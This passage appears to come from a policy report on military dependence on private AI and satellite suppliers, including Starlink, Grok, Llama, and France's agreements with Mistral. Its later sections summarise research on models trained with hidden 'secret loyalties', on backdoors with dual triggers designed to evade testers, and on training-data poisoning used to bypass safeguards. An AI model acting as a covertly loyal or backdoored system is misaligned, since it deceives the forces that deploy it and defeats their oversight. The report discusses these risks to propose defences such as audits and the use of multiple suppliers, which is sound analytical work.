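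None of these conflict-of-interest rules cover Musk's decisions about the war. He had left government by the time of the October slowdown. The procurement rules apply to bias in competitions and in advice to the government, not to running a network. An owner who refuses coverage because he sincerely fears nuclear war has no legal conflict of interest, even if his decision changes a battle. The law assumes that officials make the public decisions and is meant to keep money from distorting them, so it is of little use when a private person makes the decision.

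A contract could fill the gap by specifying the speeds and areas the supplier must serve and requiring the government's written approval for any change. In November the senators asked SpaceX to preserve its contracts, network logs and communications, and to explain by 30 November who had authorised the restrictions. Democrats could not compel an answer while Republicans ran the Senate. Before the midterm elections, The Straits Times' *US Democratic senator probes Ukraine's loss of Starshield service* reported that Blumenthal, who opened his own inquiry in October, was likely to chair the Senate's investigations panel if the Democrats won the chamber. They have since won it, so he may be able to issue subpoenas from January.

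### The same company's AI models

Grok reached the Pentagon's unclassified portal in August, and xAI had signed a contract without apparent restrictions. Those terms would reassure a commander who dislikes suppliers' rules, but they would not by themselves prevent a change to a running service, which was Ukraine's difficulty in October. Trump's June memorandum tells agencies to make sure no supplier can degrade an AI system that the military depends on, but it does not cover satellite internet.

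The Pentagon can also protect itself better when it relies on a model than when it relies on a satellite network. SpaceX could deliver a copy of Grok for the military to run on its own machines, which is not possible with a network of some 11,000 satellites.

Combining the companies adds a risk, because a quarrel over one product can spread to others. During a dispute with Trump in 2025 over a spending bill, Musk threatened to decommission the Dragon spacecraft, which carries American astronauts. He soon retracted the threat, but NASA's lawyers felt they had to examine whether it counted as notice to end a contract. Trump also threatened to cancel Musk's contracts. Elizabeth Warren reminded Rubio in a letter that the Pentagon itself had raised concerns about "depending upon billionaires and their potential fickleness". If officials objected to a change in Grok, they could switch to a rival's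 model fairly easily, but they would still be in a dispute with the company that launches their spy satellites.

An ordinary conflict of interest in procurement could also arise. Suppose Pentagon staff used Grok to draft a tender for satellite services. If SpaceX could read the logs, it would see its rivals' prices or the government's plans before bidding. The existing rules are well suited to that case, if a contracting officer thinks to ask who can see the logs.

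### Fast supply, and states that also cut off allies

The first argument in SpaceX's favour is its speed. Ukraine had service within ten hours of asking, before there was any contract. A more cautious company might have spent weeks negotiating terms first. Vadym Prystaiko, Ukraine's ambassador to Britain until 2023, said "the whole state was preserved" because officials could still reach government data stored abroad. Musk says SpaceX has also spent heavily on defeating Russian jamming.

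Governments are not obviously more dependable than private owners. The United States stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine for about a week in March 2025. In October 2026, according to Reuters, American officials threatened to withhold warnings of Russian missile launches. Zelensky said they had briefly cut some support, which Trump and Rubio denied. Trump promised Ukraine a licence to make Patriot interceptors in July 2026, then said within weeks that he had not decided. If Reuters' sources are right, the Starshield slowdown was a government decision, so full state ownership of the network would not have prevented it. Government control would protect American forces from Musk's decisions, but it would leave Ukraine dependent on the White House.

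California Democrats wrote to Trump's chief of staff that either a contractor had made "life-and-death national security decisions" or the president had cut an ally's communications. Representative Liccardo's office (2026) called both possibilities profoundly concerning. This uncertainty is itself a problem for Ukraine. Zelensky said it was "like ping-pong" because SpaceX and Washington each told him the other was responsible (UA.News' *Zelenskyy said there have been positive signals from the U.S. regarding Starshield*).

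Most governments have chosen to reduce their dependence on Starlink by adding a second supplier, though none matches it. OneWeb, the most advanced European rival, had about 650 satellites in mid-2025, against more than 7,900 for SpaceX. Taiwan is building its own network. ČT24's *Omezení „Hvězdného štítu” Ukrajině odhalilo zranitelnost moderních armád* reports that Ukraine responded to the October limits by successfully testing its own guidance system, and that it is developing satellites. Poland, which has paid for many of Ukraine's terminals, uses several military and commercial networks for its own forces and accepts the extra cost. "In wartime, you want redundancy," its foreign minister, Radosław Sikorski, said in 2025.

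## Models the state runs itself, through open weights and France's agreement with Mistral

An army can hold its own copy of a model that the developer still owns, to guard against a supplier interrupting its service. It can download an open-weight model, or it can pay a developer to install a model, as France's forces do with the French company Mistral AI.

### Llama's military ban and ChatBIT

Meta began releasing its Llama models in 2023. Its acceptable use policy forbade using them for military purposes, warfare or espionage. In a June 2024 paper, six Chinese researchers described ChatBIT, a tool they had built on an early Llama model with 13 billion parameters. Two of their three institutions belonged to the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese army's main research body. The researchers had trained the model further on about 100,000 records of military dialogue to answer military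 questions and help process intelligence. Reuters reported on the paper on 1 November 2024, and Meta replied that any use by the Chinese army was unauthorised.

Three days later Meta announced an exception for US agencies working on defence and for their contractors, including Lockheed Martin and Palantir. Until then the ban had mainly restrained companies that obey licences because a breach could cost them money, and it had not restrained the Chinese researchers. The paper is evidence of research but does not show that Chinese units ever used the tool.

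Such a licence is hard to enforce. A developer that publishes weights cannot see who runs them, and the public learned of ChatBIT only because its makers wrote about it. A developer that discovers a breach can withdraw permission, but the copy keeps working. The developer can also sue, but a foreign army is unlikely to appear in an American court or obey its judgment. Microsoft, by contrast, could disable an Israeli unit's cloud subscriptions within weeks of a newspaper report, because it owned the servers.

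Open weights appeal to governments for the same reason that Meta's ban failed. Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, argues that a state holding the weights no longer depends on the vendor's policies, its finances or its staff's security clearances. This is true of the version the state already holds, but not of later versions, because the developer can stop publishing weights at any time.

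### The Pentagon's agreements with Nvidia and Reflection AI

On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements to put eight companies' AI on its classified networks, according to *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (Breaking Defense, 2026). The companies included the chipmaker Nvidia, which also publishes open-weight models, and Reflection AI, a start-up that *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (Martin, 2026) describes as an open-source developer. The Pentagon's Emil Michael called open source "a new effort here at the department" and presented it as part of the answer to the department's earlier reliance on one partner, meaning Anthropic.

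Little is known about the terms. The Pentagon did not announce when the models would be available or what it would pay, and some firms were still settling details. According to *Pentagon Adds Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon, and Reflection AI to Classified AI Push* (Curry, 2026), the arrangement allows "any lawful use". In July, Senator Warren's office complained in its *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) that the Pentagon had released no meaningful information about contractual guardrails. The missing information matters most for the hosted models, because a supplier that has published its weights can enforce little anyway.

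Anyone can download these models, so the Pentagon is probably contracting for help with installation, adaptation and later versions. It is also getting less variety than one might expect from the list of names, because Nvidia is an investor in Reflection.

The Pentagon has reportedly also been working on bringing several language models into government-owned environments. This would not by itself give the state the right to change the models, because a company can keep its rights to a model that runs in a government data centre, and even keep its own engineers there. The Pentagon's 2025 advice to plan for retraining rights therefore applies equally to models on the state's own servers.

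### France and Mistral

France's armed forces ministry began with open weights. Early in 2025 it opened GenIAl.intradef, a platform it called "secure and sovereign", to all its civilian and military staff (Ministère des Armées, 2025). According to LeMagIT's *Le ministère des Armées officialise son accord-cadre avec Mistral AI* (2026), the platform runs on the ministry's own network infrastructure and offers a chatbot, translation and summaries. An in-house team built it, partly to avoid the delays and costs of outside contractors, and regularly replaces the open-weight models behind it. It passed 100,000 users at the end of 2025. RSIS (2026), a research school in Singapore, sees this as a sign that France defines sovereignty more as control over data and the conditions of use than as isolation.

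For more demanding work the ministry turned to Mistral. In March 2025 the two signed an accord to do joint research, including on robotics and models small enough to run on equipment, and to turn some of the results into products. A framework agreement followed on 16 December 2025. Army Recognition's *France deploys Mistral AI across military to accelerate operational decision making* (2026) reports that it lasts three years. The agreement lets all the armed forces, and public bodies such as the Atomic Energy Commission, use Mistral's models, software and services. The ministry's agency for defence AI, AMIAD, manages it.

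Mistral has said it will deploy its products on "France's own infrastructure" and fine-tune models on defence data, according to CNA's *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement* (2026). The French wording that LeMagIT quotes is looser and could also cover a private data centre in France. For secret work, the state has its own supercomputer, ASGARD, which was delivered in September 2025 and can train and run models on data classified up to "Secret Spécial France", according to the French Senate report *Les drones, la lutte anti-drones et l'usage de l'intelligence artificielle* (Le Gleut, Conway-Mouret and Blanc, 2026).

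Mistral therefore does at least some of the adapting, using data that the ministry supplies. Neither side has said publicly whether the ministry may retrain the models without the company, who owns a model tuned on military data, or whether the forces may keep running it after the three years. Mistral's usual terms for software on a customer's own machines include a licence fee, so the ministry might then hold working weights that it has no right to use.

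Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, testified under oath to a parliamentary inquiry on 12 May 2026. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 42* (2026), he said that Mistral claims no say over what the ministry finally does with its products, because the armed forces have a democratic legitimacy that a company lacks. He said Mistral's duty is to explain how the tools work and how reliable they are, and the army then decides how to use them.

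Mistral, a supplier, is making the same argument that the Pentagon made against Anthropic, and it suits Mistral's business. AFP's *Mistral says would not interfere if its AI is used* (2026) puts defence at 10 to 15 percent of the company's revenue, with contracts for the French, Singaporean and Luxembourg forces. Mensch told AFP that Mistral is still responsible for choosing whom it works with, so the company judges customers once, before the sale. The French state also checks sales abroad through export controls.

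He also told AFP that Mistral always deploys its systems "in environments where we can unplug them", but when a system runs on an army's servers, the army is the one that can shut it down.

### What an open model gives up in capability

The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by some months. Grogan argued in March 2026 that they had caught up, but his main example is better evidence of a short lag. He says that R1, which the Chinese developer DeepSeek released in January 2025, matched or exceeded OpenAI's o1, which OpenAI had first shown in September 2024.

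He also notes that the leading open models come mostly from China. Western armies have good reason to avoid those for sensitive work, so the open models they are willing to use are further behind.

A few months' lag matters little for translation or summaries but a great deal for finding software flaws, because an opponent with a better model finds them first. Mensch told the inquiry that Mistral's models could find every vulnerability publicly credited to Anthropic's Mythos. Even if they can, a flaw that someone else has already announced is easier to find than an unknown one. His stronger argument was that letting Mythos scan the French army's code was unthinkable, because France could never undo the dependence. On that view, a weaker model that the state controls is preferable to a better one run by a foreign company.

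Two things narrow the gap between open and closed models in practice. First, closed models also reach military networks late. ChatGPT Mil, for example, took about six months of work before the Pentagon could offer it even for unclassified use. Second, an army can train an open model on its own data, which a general model has never seen. Grogan argues that much of what users experience as capability comes from this later training, not from the expensive first stage.

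The French Senate report shows that an army may be far from using that advantage. AMIAD told the senators that its staff still collect much of their data by hand, sometimes by travelling to a unit to fetch it. Drone training flights produce large amounts of video and flight data every day, and the forces often erase it.

### A design with replaceable models

If every model will soon be out of date and any supplier may leave, an army can build its systems to depend little on any single model. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) describes such a design. It defines "decision sovereignty" as a state's control over which AI outputs may inform which actions, which model handles which task, which version runs, what the system refuses, what it records and who gives final approval.

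They describe how a supplier can erode that control without commanding anyone or having bad intentions. It can build refusals into the model or its terms, change the model's behaviour through an update, or threaten to withdraw. It may be the only party able to explain why the system suppressed an answer. Staff may also gradually stop asking for things that the dominant model does not do well.

Their remedy has six layers. Suppose an intelligence officer wants to know whether lorries in a satellite image are carrying ammunition.

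1. The input layer labels the image with its source, records how reliable that source is and notes any uncertainty.
2. One or more models analyse the image. They may come from different companies, but each must return its answer in the same format, so that engineers can swap one for another without rebuilding the rest.
3. Orchestration software owned by the state decides which model gets the task, checks whether its answer is confident enough, and turns to another model if the first is unavailable or restricted.
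4. A further layer applies the state's own rules. It might, for instance, send any site near a school to a human reviewer.
5. A designated officer must approve any consequential action. No model's answer can launch anything by itself.
6. The system logs the model, its version, the prompt, the rules that applied, what people changed and what happened, so that staff can investigate an error or return to an earlier version.

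Wei and Shu suggest that buyers ask whether a mission could continue if one supplier changed its policy, withdrew or failed certification. A system that can switch between models handles that problem well. The Pentagon's experience in 2026 is the closest thing to a trial, because Maven already let Palantir replace one company's model with another's. Removing Claude from all the Pentagon's systems still took seven months, so replacement is only quick if the army has already tested and approved a second model. That means paying to keep at least two models ready.

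The state also has to own the orchestration layer, which in Maven belongs to Palantir, or it will only have changed which supplier it depends on. Wei and Shu present their design as the public version of a method whose inner workings they keep as a trade secret, so a state that bought the full method would depend on them. They acknowledge that their argument is conceptual, and nobody has tested it.

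France is moving in a similar direction. La Lettre's *French military toughens procurement rules to speed shift to AI* (2026) reports that the arms procurement agency is reviewing its contract clauses to force suppliers to adopt open architectures, into which the ministry could fit AI from start-ups or AMIAD. Mistral, Thales, Safran.AI and Airbus are developing Arcadia, a French counterpart to Maven. If the consortium owns Arcadia as Palantir owns Maven, France will depend on a domestic supplier as the United States does.

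The design does more for continuity than for safety. It lets the state work around a supplier's refusal, so the only remaining limits are those the state writes into its own layers. Wei and Shu's rule that no output may trigger force directly is stricter than current American policy, but a government that owns the software can delete the rule.

The design also does not reveal whether a model's answers are honest. The layers check an answer's format and stated confidence, and whether the rules allow it. If a model had learned to overlook certain vehicles, its report would pass every check and the officer would approve it in good faith.

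### A model that secretly serves its maker

The D.C. Circuit treated the limits that Anthropic openly trains into Claude as a form of control that continues after delivery. A hidden purpose trained into a model would also continue after delivery. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, calls this a "secret loyalty", meaning that the system appears to serve the institution that uses it while advancing someone else's interests.

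Forethought thinks the person most likely to benefit from a loyal model is a senior executive at a leading AI company. It describes a chief executive who has replaced many employees with AI systems that obey him, and who orders them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. Each generation then helps build the next, until a model with the same loyalty reaches the armed forces. The buyer may test the model carefully, but the company's AI systems may already have put great effort into helping it pass. If one company is far ahead, it may also be the only one with the expertise to examine its model.

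Forethought says this depends on AI much more capable than existed in April 2025, when the deception developers could train into a model was basic and easy to discover. It also thought that inserting a loyalty unnoticed would be very difficult because it took so much technical work. That is becoming less reassuring, because hiding something in code gets easier as fewer people write and read it. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) cites a leading engineer at Anthropic who reported that AI had written all the code he contributed in December 2025.

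Simpler forms of tampering are already possible. A backdoor makes a model misbehave when it meets a particular trigger, such as a phrase. Banerjee and Aarne describe research by Anthropic in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They give the example of an autonomous weapon that does not attack anything bearing a certain visual mark. An attacker can also require two triggers at once, such as a type of terrain and a date format, so that testers are very unlikely to activate the backdoor by accident.

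Attackers can poison a model's training data without the developer's cooperation. In 2025 a security researcher planted text in public code repositories, DeepSeek's R1 learned from it, and users could then bypass the model's safeguards. An army that downloads open weights also gets any vulnerabilities introduced through the training data, which developers rarely publish.

Forethought proposes that auditors examine the model, its training data and its training code, and that companies have security strong enough to stop their own executives from tampering. It also proposes that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers, so that no one person could secretly influence all of those systems.

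An army that uses models from several suppliers could more easily notice a disloyal one, because it could put the same question to two models and investigate when their answers differed. This works only if the models are independent. Models trained on the same public internet can learn from the same poisoned text, and a model trained on a rival's outputs may copy some of the rival's faults.

Banerjee and Aarne recommend four defences: securing the developer's systems, auditing the training data, examining the finished model, and monitoring it in use on the assumption that it might be compromised. Holding the weights helps an army with the last two, because it can examine the model from the inside and watch everything it does, which a customer of a hosted service cannot. It can do nothing about the developer's security or training data unless the contract lets its inspectors in before delivery.

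State control also carries a danger that Forethought takes as seriously as the first. A head of state could have military AI trained to obey him personally, even against the law. Forethought lists technically enforced terms of service among the few protections that a leader could not remove alone, but a government that runs its own copy of a model can remove them. The developer's filters can therefore be a safeguard against a disloyal government, although they are a risk if the developer is disloyal.

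### Who tests a model its developer cannot see

Once the weights are on the army's machines, only the army can check whether it is obeying a use restriction. The developer still has some influence, nearly all of it before delivery or when the army wants a newer version. It can choose its customers, decide what to train into the model, explain the model's weaknesses and decline to supply a newer version. A contract can also require it to report faults it later discovers in its commercial products, which the army would have no other way of learning about.

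The remaining limits have to come from the state's own rules. France rejects weapons that select and attack targets without human supervision or a chain of command. It accepts weapons with some autonomy if a person sets the objectives, the area and the time limits and can interrupt them. French forces therefore work under a limit much like the one Anthropic wanted, but the government can change it. The senators' July report argues that foreign competition requires an update of the doctrine.

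The state is also responsible for testing. AMIAD's SANGRIA unit evaluates algorithms before they go into defence systems. It assesses the whole system, including the means of supervising it and taking back control, because a model that is safe for summarising reports may be dangerous when connected to a weapon. The senators warn that nobody can rule out backdoors where the state does not fully control a model's development and supply, and they want evaluation to continue throughout a system's life.

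AMIAD has a small staff for this work. In March 2026 it had 202 people, 29 of them researchers, and it expects to have more than 300 by 2027. Mistral has about 1,000 employees and, according to Mensch, is spending a billion on research and development this year. Outside researchers can help with a published model, since anyone may examine it, but not with a version that Mistral has tuned on secret data.

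AMIAD's main task is to speed up the ministry's use of AI, but it also contains the unit that judges the risks. A developer has a similar conflict of interest when it tests a model it sells, which is why buyers want independent checks. A ministry that runs its own models also needs testers who do not answer to the officials responsible for deploying them.
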